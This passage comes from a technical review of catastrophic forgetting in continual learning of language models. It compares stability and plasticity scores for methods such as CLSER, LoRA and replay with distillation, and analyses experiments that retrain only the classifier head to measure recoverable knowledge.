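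In the individual runs with nearest-average scores for Qwen3-0.6B on CLINC150, a dataset of 150 kinds of user request, plain fine-tuning had a BWT of −2.9 and an FWT of 5.3. CLSER, a replay method that also keeps slowly changing copies of the model, had a BWT of −36.4 and an FWT of 47.8. CLSER seems to have forgotten far more but ended with a larger net gain, since its two scores sum to 11.4 and those for fine-tuning sum to 2.4. Another possible explanation for this pattern is that CLSER's features are especially good at separating whichever classes it is currently learning. That is instability, but it doesn't show that keeping old knowledge must reduce new learning.

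The comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is less secure still. On Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank, clustering gives LoRA a better BWT (−1.91 against −3.71) and less than half the FWT (2.70 against 6.06). Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that parameter isolation gains stability at the expense of plasticity. The rest of their results for the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, don't show a consistent pattern:

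| Dataset and score | BWT, LoRA | BWT, full | FWT, LoRA | FWT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, clustering | −1.91 | −3.71 | 2.70 | 6.06 |
| Banking77, nearest average | −3.94 | −2.27 | 6.29 | 6.67 |
| CLINC150, clustering | −8.90 | −5.63 | 6.53 | 6.33 |
| CLINC150, nearest average | −3.81 | −1.57 | 2.38 | 2.81 |
| TACRED, clustering | −10.74 | −14.57 | 2.37 | 4.36 |
| TACRED, nearest average | −6.32 | −5.99 | 4.10 | 3.61 |

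LoRA is the more stable in only two of the six rows. With nearest averages, it is the less stable on all three datasets.

### Retraining only the head

To find out how much of the forgetting is in the head, Kim and colleagues froze the backbone after the last task, then retrained the head separately on each task's training data before testing that task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three models and five benchmarks. Joint training reached 96.38%, and the last column shows how much of the gap to that figure retraining the head closed. L2KD, LAMOL_KD and PCLL all replay generated examples and train the model to imitate a teacher's outputs.

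| | Original head | Retrained head | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.07 | 74.73 | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.72 | 95.56 | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.63 | 94.14 | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.63 | 94.51 | 96.6% |

With the three replay methods, the features still contained almost all the information needed to answer correctly. Plain fine-tuning did more lasting damage, though the amount varied by dataset. The retrained head came within about a point of joint training on TACRED, which asks how two people or organizations in a sentence are related, but remained about 44 points behind on FewRel, a similar dataset with 80 relations.

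Retraining the head gives an unfairly high measure of memory, because the head trains on one task's labels just before it is tested on that task, which in effect gives it the task identity. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the result as recoverable performance, not the accuracy of a usable system.

High recovery also doesn't prove that the backbone retained what it learned during the sequence, because the pretrained features may have been good enough from the start. KLDA, which fits a classifier to the fixed features of a pretrained model, averages about 95.1% on the same benchmarks. Retraining the head on the original pretrained backbone would show how much of the recovery comes from pretraining.

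A version that could work in practice retrains only the head, once after each task, by replaying about one stored example per class from all the tasks so far. In four tests on Llama-3.2-1B, it raised average accuracy from 35.9% to 59.7% and BWT from −69.7 to −17.1, removing about three quarters of the measured forgetting. The largest memory held 180 examples.

Other evidence also suggests that forgetting affects the output side of language models. *A Deafening Silence* found a link between forgetting and the output embedding. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss appeared in tests where the model has to write an answer, such as code or a mathematical solution, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable. They caution that the two groups of tests also cover different abilities, so researchers would need multiple-choice versions of the writing tests to separate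 lost knowledge from trouble expressing it.

The published results for FGGM and EPI, which apply masks to language models, are based on the models' own answers, and these depend on both the features and the head. Testing the finished models with a newly trained probe as well would show whether the masks preserved knowledge or mainly kept the models answering in the expected form.
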